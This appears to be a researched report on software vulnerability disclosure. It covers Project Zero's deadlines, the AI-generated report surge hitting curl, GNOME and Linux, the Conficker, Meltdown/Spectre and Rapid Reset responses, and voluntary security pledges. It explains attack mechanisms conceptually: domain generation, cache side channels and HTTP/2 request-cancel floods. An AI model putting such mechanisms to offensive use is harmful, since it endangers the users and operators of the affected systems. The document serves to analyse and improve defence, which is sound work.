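### Why a deadline works without a contract

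The researcher in this example chose 30 May without the maintainers' agreement, and she can publish on that date without anyone's help, since a blog post is enough. As long as only she and the maintainers know of the flaw, they lose almost nothing by delaying a fix and save themselves some work. If the flaw is still unfixed when she publishes, customers ask why and attackers know where to look. The maintainers cannot postpone these consequences, because the researcher controls the date.

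A reporting deadline also avoids the free-rider problem, because the report goes to the only party that can write the official patch, which cannot leave the work to anyone else. When several makers share a flaw, they need an embargo, and a deadline set by a single finder gives her less control.

A deadline works only if the maker believes the finder will publish, though. A finder who cares about users may hesitate to publish a flaw because doing so leaves them exposed, and a maker that expects her to hesitate will ignore the deadline. Project Zero has made its deadlines credible mainly by enforcing them consistently. By its own count, it extended the deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases, including Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws for which it allowed 216 days.

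The team also argues that publishing helps attackers little. Most of its reports describe only one of several flaws that an attacker would have to combine, so much of the work would remain, and anyone capable of doing it could probably find other flaws unaided. Makers also meet most deadlines, so the team publishes only a handful of unfixed flaws. This defence of the policy is reasonable, but it depends on exploits being hard to write and unfixed flaws being few.

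Deadlines are also less effective in some cases. A company may silence researchers by threatening to sue them, which is one reason the joint guidance of July 2026 includes "safe harbor" wording, a promise not to take legal action against people who report in good faith. Volunteers who maintain a project in their spare time have no sales to lose if a flaw is published. And a mathematical weakness in an encryption method may have no patch, so the finder cannot demand one within 90 days.

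### Do deadlines speed up patches?

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, to estimate how disclosure affects the speed of patching. It found that disclosure made software makers 137% more likely to patch. For example, a maker with a 10% chance of releasing a patch in a given week while the flaw was secret would have about a 24% chance once the flaw was public. Instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Makers also responded faster when CERT/CC handled the report, perhaps because they knew and trusted the center.

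The flaws that became public early were not chosen at random, and attackers may already have been using some of them, which would have hurried the makers anyway. Arora and colleagues also measured the effect of publication, while a deadline works mostly through the threat of it. If a maker patches on day 80 to avoid bad press, the deadline has worked even though the finder never published an unpatched flaw. The study therefore supports deadlines only indirectly, by making it plausible that the threat also hurries makers.

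Project Zero's records cover the threat directly. The table compares the team's figures for ten years with a count, taken from its public list, of reports made in 2026 whose 90-day deadline had passed by 3 November.

| Reports | Fixed within 90 days | Fixed up to 14 days late | No fix by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 to July 2025: 1,927 | 1,629 (85%) | 238 (12%) | 60 (3%) |
| 2026: 46 | 37 (80%) | 3 (7%) | 6 (13%) |

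The rise from 3% to 13% is based on six flaws, nearly all of them Google's, and one was still within the possible grace period. This is too little evidence to show that the norm is weakening.

The high ten-year figures leave out flaws that makers declined to fix, which Schoen (2022) counted. Of the 376 flaws that Project Zero reported from 2019 to 2021, makers had fixed 351 (93.4%) and declined to fix 14. Without those 14, the rate would be 97%. Schoen also warned that Project Zero's choice of targets can shift the numbers as much as any change in the makers' behaviour. Almost half of the 2019–2021 reports went to Microsoft and Apple, which have large security staffs.

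Some of the early evidence was weaker than it looked. Google (2015) reported in February that makers had fixed 85% of 154 flaws within 90 days, and 95% of the 73 flaws filed and fixed since 1 October 2014. The 95% figure was almost guaranteed to be high, because it left out flaws that were still open, and any flaw reported after mid-November could not yet have taken more than 90 days to fix.

Project Zero's best evidence that the deadline itself made a difference is that some vendors sped up over time. One, which the team does not name, became 40% faster over seven years at responding to flaws in the same product, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Together with the slow fixes before 2014, this makes a fairly good case that deadlines hurry large companies. But Google, which runs Project Zero, chose the examples, and there was no control group of vendors that received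 the same reports without a deadline.

None of these figures shows when users installed the patches. Project Zero's list has a column for the date on which the first known user device received protection, but the entry is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 flaws that makers had fixed in 2026. Even a known date would not show when the last device was protected. Research reported in Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* found that in about nine of the 15 months it covered, attackers exploited flaws at a higher rate than organisations patched them. Deadlines put pressure on makers but not on organisations that install patches late.

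### More valid reports than people can check

A reporting deadline can speed up a fix when the software's maker has engineers to spare, but in 2026 many open-source projects did not. One was curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), by curl's lead developer, describes how the project first received a wave of AI-generated reports that were politely and confidently written but false. One described a crash in a function that did not exist and included an invented debugging session. On 1 February 2026 the project stopped paying for reports and left HackerOne, the platform through which it had received them. It returned to the platform a month later, according to *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (Help Net Security, 2026).

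Then the junk reports stopped, and curl received more good reports than ever before. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg attributes the change to better tools because other projects saw it too, and the maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js support his account. By October, each report took his team between a few hours and a few days to handle, and the better ones took longer. Many described real bugs that were not vulnerabilities, and AI tools are still bad at telling the two apart. Confirmed flaws were usually quick to fix, but reporters rarely supplied a fix.

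Junk reports are still a problem for some recipients. In May 2026 GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, began requiring a working demonstration of an attack with every report because too many showed no real danger. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, complained about duplicates. People using the same tools kept finding the same flaws, and their repeated reports had made the kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". Experienced researchers suffer too. Shubham Shah said he no longer wanted to send original work to programmes that could not tell him from a newcomer without credibility.

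Keeping vulnerability reports private adds to the work of handling them. Stanley, a coordinator for large open-source projects that keep reports private for up to 90 days, wrote in April that their processes were "bursting at the seams" and that trying to manage every report in private was part of the problem (*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, 2026). At GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux, one man had tracked all security reports since 2020. He announced that he would stop taking new ones in November 2026, and nobody else was doing the job at the time (Help Net Security, *AI-generated reports push GNOME to shorten its disclosure window*, 2026).

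Pressure alone cannot help such projects. If a team receives 10 valid reports a week and can fix 6, its backlog grows by 4 a week. If it handles reports in the order they arrive, new ones will start to miss a 90-day deadline after about 19 weeks, and a 30-day deadline after about 6. Under either deadline, 4 reports in 10 will eventually go public without a fix unless somebody adds engineers or writes patches for the team.

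The real gap may be wider than in this example. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) describes a study by the security firm Tuskira of the flaws that Anthropic's Mythos Preview found in open-source code. Tuskira reported about 25 verified flaws a day against 1.5 credited repairs. Tuskira treats the number of repairs as a minimum because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Maintainers typically acknowledged a report within hours, so they do not seem to have been ignoring the problem.

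### Shorter deadlines, or no secrecy at all

GNOME responded by cutting its deadline from 90 to 30 days for reports from August 2026 onwards. Michael Catanzaro, who tracked the reports, had noticed that maintainers either fixed a valid flaw within a few weeks or left it until the deadline, so the later weeks achieved little. He applies the same rule to every report because finders rarely admit to using AI. Help Net Security reports that the Linux kernel project goes further and immediately discloses flaws from reports that appear to be AI-generated, reasoning that attackers probably know about them already. Catanzaro thinks this is too harsh on maintainers, who might rush a fix.

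The kernel's reasoning reopens an old dispute about how often attackers know of a flaw before its maker does. Suppose the chance that an attacker independently finds a given flaw is 0.1% a day. The chance is then about 9% over 90 days and 3% over 30, so the longer deadline adds only 6 percentage points of risk. If AI raises the daily chance to 2%, the risk rises to about 84% over 90 days and 45% over 30. At that rate, keeping a flaw secret for a long time does little to protect users, and fixing it quickly becomes much more valuable.

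There is some evidence that several people are now more likely to find the same flaw independently. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst, reported a flaw that let people order from an online shop for nothing. Ten others had reported it in the previous six weeks. That flaw was probably easy to find, and deeper ones may attract fewer finders. But more than one person also found "Dirty Frag", a serious flaw in the Linux kernel. One finder had agreed on a five-day embargo with the companies and projects that distribute Linux, but within hours others who had found the same class of flaw published it. No distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

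Valsorda, the former head of security for the programming language Go, used to teach that maintainers owed finders a prompt answer in return for insight and confidentiality. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), he argues that anybody, including attackers, can now get the insight from a language model, so confidentiality is worth much less and maintainers should concentrate on judging and fixing flaws. This is convincing for flaws that widely available models can find, but less so for flaws that only the strongest models can find, as long as developers restrict access to those models. Those flaws may stay secret for months, until open-weight models catch up.

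Anand's other example weakens the case for the 30 days that Project Zero gives users to install a fix. He used a language model to turn a published patch for React, a popular tool for building websites, into a working exploit in 30 minutes. Anand is an expert, and a beginner might have taken longer or failed. Anil Madhavapeddy makes a similar point about public clues in InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) and calls for faster patches and releases.

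Organizations would also have to install fixes faster. Alger (2026) reported in May that US officials had considered giving government offices three days to fix critical flaws, instead of an average of two to three weeks. A fix can break working programs, so companies commonly spend two to six weeks testing an update to an ordinary software package, by Tuskira's estimate. Emily Fox of Red Hat, which sells Linux to companies, warns against letting AI's pace dictate the disclosure procedure. Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that disclosure still needs people who trust one another.

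Governments have not settled how AI developers should disclose vulnerabilities. According to the June issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026), a 2026 US executive order provides for a clearinghouse to coordinate scanning and patch distribution but sets out no procedure for disclosing the flaws that AI models find. The developers therefore set their own disclosure terms, as CERT/CC and Project Zero once did.

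AI developers cannot adopt Project Zero's terms unchanged, because Project Zero defended publishing unfixed flaws on the assumption that there would be few of them. When Tuskira counted, about 94% of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported had no visible patch. Many of the reports were recent, but if the share stayed near that level, a strict 90-day deadline would make well over a thousand unfixed flaws public within a few months, at a time when AI makes exploits easier to write. Maintainers could reasonably doubt that any responsible company would publish so many, and the deadline would no longer push them to act. Torvalds asks people who find bugs with AI to send a patch as well. An AI developer that did this for every flaw could keep a short deadline, because maintainers would only have to check the patch and release it.

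## Three joint responses by internet companies: Conficker, Meltdown and Spectre, and HTTP/2 Rapid Reset

A reporting deadline puts pressure on one software maker at a time, so it helps less when several companies must act together and one company's failure can undo the others' work. Internet companies faced that problem with Conficker, a worm (a program that spreads by itself between computers) that appeared in 2008. They faced it again with Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in most modern processors that researchers reported in 2017, and with Rapid Reset, a method of flooding websites with traffic that attackers began to use in 2023. Competitors worked together in all three cases, although no law required it.

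### Conficker: registering the names before the attacker did

The Conficker worm began to spread about four weeks after Microsoft released a patch for the Windows flaw it used. In January 2009 the security firm Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011). The US Department of Homeland Security commissioned that study, which is based on interviews with 15 members of the group that fought the worm. By January 2009, Conficker had formed a botnet, a network of millions of hijacked machines set up to receive commands from whoever had written it.

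Older botnets received commands through a few dozen fixed domain names, which defenders learned to block. Conficker computed a new list of 250 names every day, and infected machines tried them every three hours. The worm's author could compute each day's list in advance and needed to register only one name and put a server behind it. The machines also checked a digital signature before accepting anything, so a defender who registered one of the names could not take over the botnet.

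Researchers soon worked out the calculation and could produce future lists of domain names. If they registered or blocked every name first, the infected machines would receive no instructions. But they had to secure all 250 names every day, because the worm's author needed only one. This is Varian's weakest-link case, with an opponent who is actively searching for the gap.

The defenders also had to decide who would pay. In late 2008 the security firm FireEye had used the same method against Srizbi, a spam botnet, but it ran out of money for registrations after about two weeks and the criminals regained control. Against Conficker, the firm Support Intelligence was registering 500 names a day, at first at its own expense, according to *Conficker Summary and Review* by Piscitello (2010), who worked for ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names. The burden fell largely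 on one person, though Windows users everywhere benefited. Symantec, Microsoft and others contributed, but the people involved still thought the arrangement could not last.

ICANN and the registries largely removed the cost. A registry keeps the master list of names under an ending such as .com, so it can block a name without buying it. ICANN waived its fees, which it had never before been asked to do for a security threat, and most domain name sellers did not charge either.

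Only a few organisations had to cooperate. Three companies, Verisign, Neustar and Afilias, ran the five top-level domains that the first version of Conficker used. A second version added three country domains, including China's .cn, and the Chinese authorities agreed to help sooner than the Conficker Working Group had expected. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 2* (2009) traces the group's growth from an email list of nine people in late January to more than 30 organisations on 12 February, when it announced itself. By that day it had registered every domain name that Conficker would use over the next ten days.

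The group pointed the names at "sinkholes", servers that recorded which machines contacted them. As a second safeguard, the security firm Kaspersky and OpenDNS, a service that looks up domain names for its users, computed a year's worth of names and sent OpenDNS users' machines to the sinkholes even if the worm's author had registered one of those names.

The sinkhole records were valuable to companies that sold security services, and none of them wanted a rival to control the records. Georgia Tech, a university, held them as a neutral party, under agreements about who could use them. Access to the records is a private benefit of the kind Olson recommended. The Rendon Group found that members had joined out of altruism, but listed publicity, the chance to make money from data and the fear of being left out as other likely motives.

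### From 250 names to 50,000

Four days after the public announcement, researchers identified a version of the worm that could receive updates without using a domain name. A more extensive rewrite, usually called Conficker C, followed within weeks. From 1 April 2009 it would generate 50,000 domain names a day across about 110 domain endings, most of them national. The group had less than three weeks to persuade registries in more than 100 countries to cooperate.

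ICANN sent each registry a list of the names it needed to block. Piscitello reports that some refused to act without a court order, and even one day's delay can defeat the purpose when the list changes daily. One registry accused ICANN of threatening it. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) claims that all 110 registries cooperated. The Rendon Group's estimate, "the vast majority", is more believable, since a few registries said that their national rules forbade them to cooperate. On 1 April infected machines began contacting the new names, and nothing happened.

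The larger list made mistakes much more likely. Suppose each registry has a 99% chance of blocking its whole share on a given day, independently of the others. All of them would succeed on about 92% of days with eight registries, but on only about 33% with 110. Piscitello concluded that the method "does not scale", because the worm's author could lengthen the list with almost no effort, while every addition made work for others.

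The longer list had a drawback for the author too. Each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so one free name would reach about 1% of the machines in a day, whereas under the earlier versions it could reach nearly every machine online. The earlier versions had also infected many more computers, so a free name on the shorter list was much more dangerous.

Such gaps occurred in March 2009, when human error left two or three names from the short list unregistered (The Rendon Group gives both numbers). The worm's author used them to upgrade machines to version C. In all, nearly a million computers received the upgrade despite the group's efforts. The members were volunteers, many with other full-time jobs, and had little time to check the lists twice. Later they prepared the lists months ahead, and Microsoft describes automated checks that confirmed each name's status before the worm was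 due to use it.

### The orders stopped, but the infections remained

Members of the Conficker Working Group regarded keeping Conficker's author from controlling the botnet as their greatest success. This claim is mostly justified for the first two versions but weaker for version C, which let infected machines pass updates directly to one another. In April 2009 the author used that route to install a fake antivirus program and a program for sending spam. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, report that the fake antivirus program sold for $50 to $100 and that close to a million people bought it, though some of them may not have received it through Conficker.

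Nobody knows what Conficker's author would have done without the group's work. The Rendon Group observed that the author did not seem to have tried very hard, perhaps frightened by the publicity. Its interviewees were also judging their own work, although several insisted that the study should not play down failures.

They criticized the second task, cleaning the infected machines, harshly, and some called it an "absolute failure". One year after the outbreak, between five and thirteen million computers were still infected with the early versions. The group could see the internet addresses of infected machines but had no authority over them. Conficker was also designed to use few resources, so owners often had no reason to suspect an infection. Some ran pirated copies of Windows and rarely installed updates.

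Asghari and colleagues later used the sinkhole records to follow the cleanup in 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. Germany, Japan, Australia and others had set up national centres that offered removal tools and helped internet providers warn customers. The researchers expected machines in those countries to recover faster, but found no visible effect from the centres. A country's level of technical development and its use of unlicensed software explained much more of the difference between countries. After six years, nearly a million machines remained infected, and the cleanup seemed to be even slower than people's replacement of computers running Windows XP.

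The comparison is not entirely fair to the centres. Staff at the German centre said that much of the country's response to Conficker came before it opened, and some internet providers may have thought a botnet without a controller was not worth phoning customers about. But the infections did not die out on their own. The security firm Trend Micro counted over 2.5 million of them in 2017, according to CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old*.

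Perhaps a hundred organisations had to act to block the domain names, and each could do its part centrally. But millions of owners had to clean their own infected machines, and most of them had never heard of the agreement. These owners were what Olson's theory calls a latent group.

### Meltdown and Spectre: half a year of secrecy

Unlike with Conficker, where a patch already existed, companies first had to write the fixes for Meltdown and Spectre, and they tried to do so before anyone else found out about the flaws.

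Modern processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting the work early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the result but leaves traces in its cache, a small, fast memory. A malicious program can measure those traces and infer data it has no right to read, such as another program's passwords. Cloud customers were especially exposed because several often share one processor. Software updates could block some of these attacks, but fully fixing most of the flaws required new processor designs.

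| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | Google's Project Zero reports the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm, with the usual 90 days to fix them |
| Later in 2017 | Project Zero extends the deadline because the fixes are complex |
| November 2017 | Clues begin to appear in public |
| 3 January 2018 | The companies publish after press reports; Intel tells US-CERT, the US government's response team |
| 9 January 2018 | Planned date of publication |

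The clues came partly from Linux, whose developers work in public. Outsiders noticed them rushing through a large change to how the system separates memory, with little explanation. On 2 January the technology news site The Register reported that the change concealed a serious processor flaw, and the companies gave up the embargo the next day.

Art Manion of CERT/CC later told the US Senate that such an embargo should widen in up to three rounds (Manion, 2018, *Written Testimony of Art Manion*). The first round includes the companies that made the flawed part, in this case Intel, AMD and Arm. The second adds companies that build on the part and can help fix it, here the makers of operating systems, such as Microsoft, Google and Apple. In rare cases, a third adds large service providers and bodies that protect critical infrastructure.

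The largest cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, learned of the flaws during the embargo. On the day of publication, Amazon announced that it had already protected all but a small percentage of the machines in its main computing service. Smaller competitors had to start from scratch. DigitalOcean complained that the embargo had limited its ability to judge the danger to its customers. Bryan Cantrill, the chief technology officer of Joyent, a Samsung-owned cloud provider, told The Wall Street Journal that others had a six-month head start. Both companies sold the same kind of service as Amazon to customers who faced the same risk, so the embargo gave the largest providers a commercial advantage as well as time to protect people.

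### Whom to tell, and when

None of the companies notified US-CERT or CERT/CC before the flaws became public, SecurityWeek reported, based on the companies' replies to questions from Congress. Senator John Thune, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said that only IBM had contacted the US government before 3 January, according to MeriTalk. Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018) recounts that Intel had reportedly alerted Chinese customers before that date, including, according to the Wall Street Journal, Lenovo and Alibaba. Senators worried that the Chinese government might have learned of the flaws from these companies. But Alibaba had a technical reason to know because it runs a large cloud service, and a rule that favoured American companies would have left its customers exposed.

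MacRumors (2018) reported that Intel defended its silence by saying it had seen no sign of hackers using the flaws. Companies also feared that each additional recipient would make a leak more likely. Some thought it unfair to tell one government and not others, especially as governments are also their customers and regulators. A government may also want to exploit an unpatched flaw itself. Manion suggested that companies could select governments they trusted to keep the secret and to use it only for defence.

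Thune rejected the companies' reasoning. After a hearing on 11 July 2018, he called the late or missing notifications "a big mistake" and said that Intel, which had declined to testify, should have attended, according to CyberScoop. He and Representative Greg Walden then wrote to CERT/CC, warning that late notice to companies that must test patches thoroughly could significantly increase the risks (quoted in Senate Commerce Committee, *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*, 2018). Neither the hearing nor the letter required anyone to improve future notifications.

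Manion was milder, judging the process "reasonably successful" because fierce competitors had cooperated and large providers had protected many users at once. But he thought it had leaned too far towards preventing leaks, and said his own organisation would have told more people. As a professional coordinator whom the companies had bypassed, he had an interest in that view, but he also had evidence for it. He knew of no leak by the US government teams he worked with, and of only a few by organisations that CERT/CC had told, over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases.

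Arithmetic supports Manion's advice to use shorter embargoes when more parties are involved. Suppose each organisation that knows a secret has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in any month. If 10 organisations know it for six months, the chance that none of them leaks it is about 74%. If 100 do, the chance falls to about 5%. But if 90 of those 100 are told only for the last two weeks, it is about 59%. Telling smaller cloud providers and response teams late is therefore much safer than telling them at the start, and much more useful to them than not telling them at all.

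Two weeks' notice would also have allowed for an early leak. Microsoft had a programme that informed qualified governments five days before a planned disclosure. Meltdown and Spectre became public six days early, so even a government in the programme would have had no warning.

The secrecy harmed people outside the embargo. Security teams spent days working out how dangerous the flaws were and neglected other problems that may have been more urgent. Updates slowed busy servers, and some owners had to buy more capacity. Faulty updates from Intel caused instability, others from Microsoft stopped some AMD computers from starting, and an early fix for Windows 7 let any user take full control of the machine.

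Manion attributes these failures to the technical difficulty of the flaws and, in some cases, to a lack of time. But Intel and Microsoft were part of the embargo and had months to prepare. Secrecy may also have contributed, because it excluded many of the people who could have tested the updates on ordinary machines. Manion thought the updates might not improve security much for individual users, and he advised operators of industrial control systems to test them thoroughly before installing them.

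### Rapid Reset: three rivals see the same flood

In August 2023 Google, Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for other organisations' websites, each noticed floods of web requests larger than any they had seen. These were denial-of-service attacks, which send a website so many requests that it cannot answer real visitors. The three companies compared what they saw and found that the attackers were exploiting a feature of HTTP/2, a widely used set of rules for communication between browsers and web servers.

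HTTP/2 lets a browser request many items over one connection without waiting for each to arrive. Servers limit how many requests can be open at the same time, often to about 100. If each response takes a twentieth of a second, a client can make at most about 2,000 requests per second over that connection. But HTTP/2 also lets a browser cancel a request, for example when the user leaves the page, and a cancelled request no longer counts towards the limit. The attackers repeatedly sent requests and immediately cancelled them, so they never reached the limit, but the server still did some work for every request.

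Google measured a peak of 398 million requests per second during the Rapid Reset attacks, Cloudflare 201 million and Amazon Web Services 155 million. Google's previous record, from 2022, was 46 million, and Cloudflare's, from early 2023, was 71 million. According to Cloudflare, the attack on its network came from only about 20,000 machines, which works out at roughly 10,000 requests per second from each. The companies measured these peaks on their own networks, so outsiders could not check them, and a company that sells protection against such attacks has a reason to publicise a record.

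On 10 October 2023 the three companies jointly disclosed the attack method. They had already informed makers of web server software so that patches would be ready. Anyone could examine the HTTP/2 weakness and the patches, so this part of the companies' account was much easier to verify than the peak attack traffic they reported.

A few companies could protect so many websites because their machines sit between the sites and their visitors. A visitor to a site that uses Cloudflare connects to one of Cloudflare's machines, which handles the HTTP/2 connection and passes on only legitimate requests. Google and Amazon do the same for many of their cloud customers. Once Cloudflare had configured its machines to detect rapid cancellations and close the connection, millions of sites were protected without their owners installing anything or knowing of the attack. Cloudflare acknowledged that some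 visitors to its customers' sites had received error messages during the first wave, before the fix was in place.

Like Windows owners in 2009, organisations that ran their own web servers had to install a patch themselves. For about six weeks, some attackers knew the method while most of these organisations did not. Earlier publication would have warned them, but it would also have taught the method to many more attackers before patches existed. A delay of a few weeks to prepare patches therefore seems easier to justify than half a year of silence towards smaller cloud providers, although the small server operators had no say in the delay.

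### Why these rivals cooperated

In each case, the companies knew exactly what problem they had to solve. Conficker's list of domain names, the processor flaws behind Meltdown and Spectre, and the misuse of request cancellation in HTTP/2 Rapid Reset each gave engineers a specific task, and they could tell when they had finished it. Registries could not have worked out which domain names to block from a general promise to reduce cyber risk.

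The companies whose help was essential were also few, at least at first. Cooperation worked best where one organisation could act for many others, as a registry can for every domain name with its ending and Cloudflare can for its customers. It became harder when Conficker's author extended the worm to domains run by a hundred more registries, and it largely failed when individual owners had to fix their own machines. Hospitals, for example, cleaned computers attached to medical equipment, but infected USB sticks then reinfected them.

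The companies cooperated mostly out of self-interest, where a contract might otherwise have been needed. Microsoft wanted to protect its Windows customers, the chipmakers wanted time to repair their own products, and the cloud companies were themselves under attack. Self-interest did less to prevent free-riding in the Conficker response than in the other two, because registries gained little from blocking domain names. Some national registries later told the group that they would stop blocking names for version C, and several complained about the hours they had spent.

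Outsiders could also check the results of the Conficker and Rapid Reset responses, so they did not have to rely on goodwill alone. Anyone who had worked out how Conficker generated domain names could look one up and see whether the group controlled it, and a website that stays online during a flood of requests is evidence that its defences work. The Meltdown and Spectre embargo was harder to judge from outside while it lasted, and it was also the case in which companies most neglected smaller competitors and public bodies. Congress learned who had known what only by writing to the companies afterwards.

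The Conficker group was more open, but it still left people out. It recruited through personal contacts, and one researcher who joined late recalled that at first "nobody invited us". Members of US-CERT did not join the mailing list until mid-March 2009, months after private researchers had recognised the threat. The group had reason to be cautious, since some members suspected that the worm's author was reading the main list. But informal groups based on trust tend to admit people their members already know, so they may leave out those who most need a warning.

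Each of the three responses also dealt with a single emergency. When The Rendon Group asked Conficker's opponents whether they could have handled two such threats at once, one said they would have found a way and another said there was "no chance". A third thought they had already faced two at once, and said that Zeus, a program criminals used to steal banking passwords, had grown so large partly because "we were all working on Conficker".

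## Voluntary pledges that outsiders have checked, from Secure by Design to the White House

Technology companies have also made joint promises about their everyday conduct, rather than about a particular worm or flaw. These promises have no natural end point, so whether anyone can later tell if a company kept one depends largely on how it was worded.

In April 2018, 34 companies, including Microsoft, Facebook, Cisco and Oracle, signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. They promised to protect all their users everywhere, not to help governments attack "innocent citizens and enterprises", to give users and developers better ways to protect themselves, and to work with one another. Amazon, Apple and Google were not among the first signatories.

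The refusal to help governments is the firmest of the four promises, because a company could clearly break it. But to prove a breach, an outsider would have to uncover a secret arrangement between a company and a government and argue about whether the victims were innocent. The other three promises set no date or amount, so a company could sign, change nothing and still claim to comply. The text may have reassured foreign customers about where the companies stood, but it gave no way to measure what they did.

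### Secure by Design: seven goals and one year

In May 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tried to get more definite promises by launching the Secure by Design pledge. Software makers that signed agreed to work towards seven goals and show progress within a year of signing. The pledge was aimed at software for organisations, including cloud services, but makers of consumer software and physical products could also join.

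| Goal | What the signatory promised | What an outsider could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) | Measurably increase its use | The maker's usage figures, if published |
| Default passwords | Measurably reduce them across its products | The products |
| Classes of vulnerability | Work towards a significant, measurable reduction in at least one type of flaw | Public records of flaws |
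| Patches | Measurably increase how many customers install them | The maker's figures, if published |
| Vulnerability disclosure policy | Publish one that permits good-faith testing and rules out legal action against testers | The policy |
| CVE records | Describe flaws accurately, and promptly publish records of at least the serious ones | The records |
| Evidence of intrusions | Measurably improve customers' ability to find traces of a break-in | The products and their logs |

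The goal on disclosure policies is the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether a company has such a policy on its website. The goal on patches matters more for the risks that AI creates, because many operators install patches late. A maker can help by installing updates automatically or making them less likely to break things, but usually only the maker knows how many customers have updated.

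"Measurable" is also a weaker requirement than it seems. Suppose a company has a million customer accounts and 200,000 of them use multi-factor authentication. If 10,000 more start to use it, the share rises from 20% to 21%, which is measurable progress. The company would have kept the promise, as would one that reached 100%, but 790,000 of its accounts would still be protected by a password alone.

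The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA promotes Secure by Design principles with industry pledge* reports that the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, worked with CISA on the pledge after its first release and was happy that the agency took feedback. Consultation probably made the goals more practical and attracted more companies, but it also let those companies influence how demanding their own promises would be.

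The first 68 signatories included Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, according to Industrial Cyber's *68 software manufacturers commit to CISA’s Secure by Design pledge*. The number later reached nearly 160 and then more than 250. CISA presented this growth as an achievement of the programme. It shows that software makers wanted to be associated with the pledge, but not how many changed their products.

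### What the software makers reported

Signatories were supposed to publish what they had achieved, for example in a blog post. If they struggled, they could explain the difficulty to CISA, according to Government Technology's *More Software Companies Sign Federal Secure by Design Pledge*. This spared honest companies some embarrassment, but it also made failures less likely than successes to become public.

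CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* links to the companies' reports. Cloudflare wrote separately about account security, automatic audit logs, faster updates to the core of its operating system and fewer classes of vulnerability. Fortinet, which makes network security equipment, reported "measurable progress". Microsoft's entries include a notice telling customers to enable multi-factor authentication by 15 October 2024. That notice is better evidence than a general progress report, because customers could see whether Microsoft enforced the deadline. But Microsoft might have required this without the pledge, since stolen passwords were already a serious problem for its cloud business.

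The security firm Sophos also updated its customers on its progress, as ITPro's *Software vendors are flocking to CISA’s Secure by Design Pledge* describes. In all these cases the company chose what to measure and how to present it. A list of links to such reports lets readers compare them but is not an audit. CISA also had little recourse if a company worked on only the easy goals, as ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program* pointed out at the launch.

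The programme then lost the people who had run it. Jack Cable, the adviser who had helped to launch the pledge, left CISA in January 2025, and Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who led the Secure by Design work, resigned in April. The first 68 signatories' year ended in May, so these officials were gone when somebody should have been asking the companies for their results. CISA now labels its launch announcement as archived content, though that alone does not mean the agency has abandoned the pledge.

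### Scoring the White House commitments of 2023

Researchers outside government checked an earlier set of promises about AI more systematically. In July 2023 the leaders of seven AI companies appeared with President Biden at the White House and promised to guard against dangers ranging from cyberattacks to fraud, according to The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety*. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024.

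The 16 companies made eight commitments. They would test models for dangerous capabilities (including cyber capabilities) before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who reported weaknesses. They would also mark AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on their models, study risks to society and use AI on major social problems. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who stole them could use the model as freely as an open-weight one.

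The promises were oddly narrow at first. In July they covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, so a company slightly behind its competitors could release a new model that the promises didn't cover. The September version covered any model more powerful than the same company's current best.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For model weights, for example, they asked whether the company described secure storage, had a programme for detecting insider threats and limited access to staff who needed it. A company received a point if something it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. News reports and leaks did not count.

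Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Since two people with the same documents disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, the promises were probably too vague for the companies to have understood them in the same way.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each had 67%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed less than six months before the cut-off date. The average was 53%.

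Some points were easy to get. Every company received one for belonging to a forum on AI safety, because all 16 had joined a consortium run by the US government. The commitment to mark AI-generated content had the highest average score, 92%, partly because several companies made no sound or image models to which it would apply. By contrast, only OpenAI and Anthropic received the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. They were also the only two to publish evidence of tests covering all the risks named in the relevant commitment, including cyber capabilities.

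Protection of model weights had the lowest average score of the eight commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 67%, Amazon and Google each scored 33%, and most of the others scored 0%. The study gives the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another because it lists Palantir at 0% in the text but at 100% in the table of scores. The commitment ranks last with either average.

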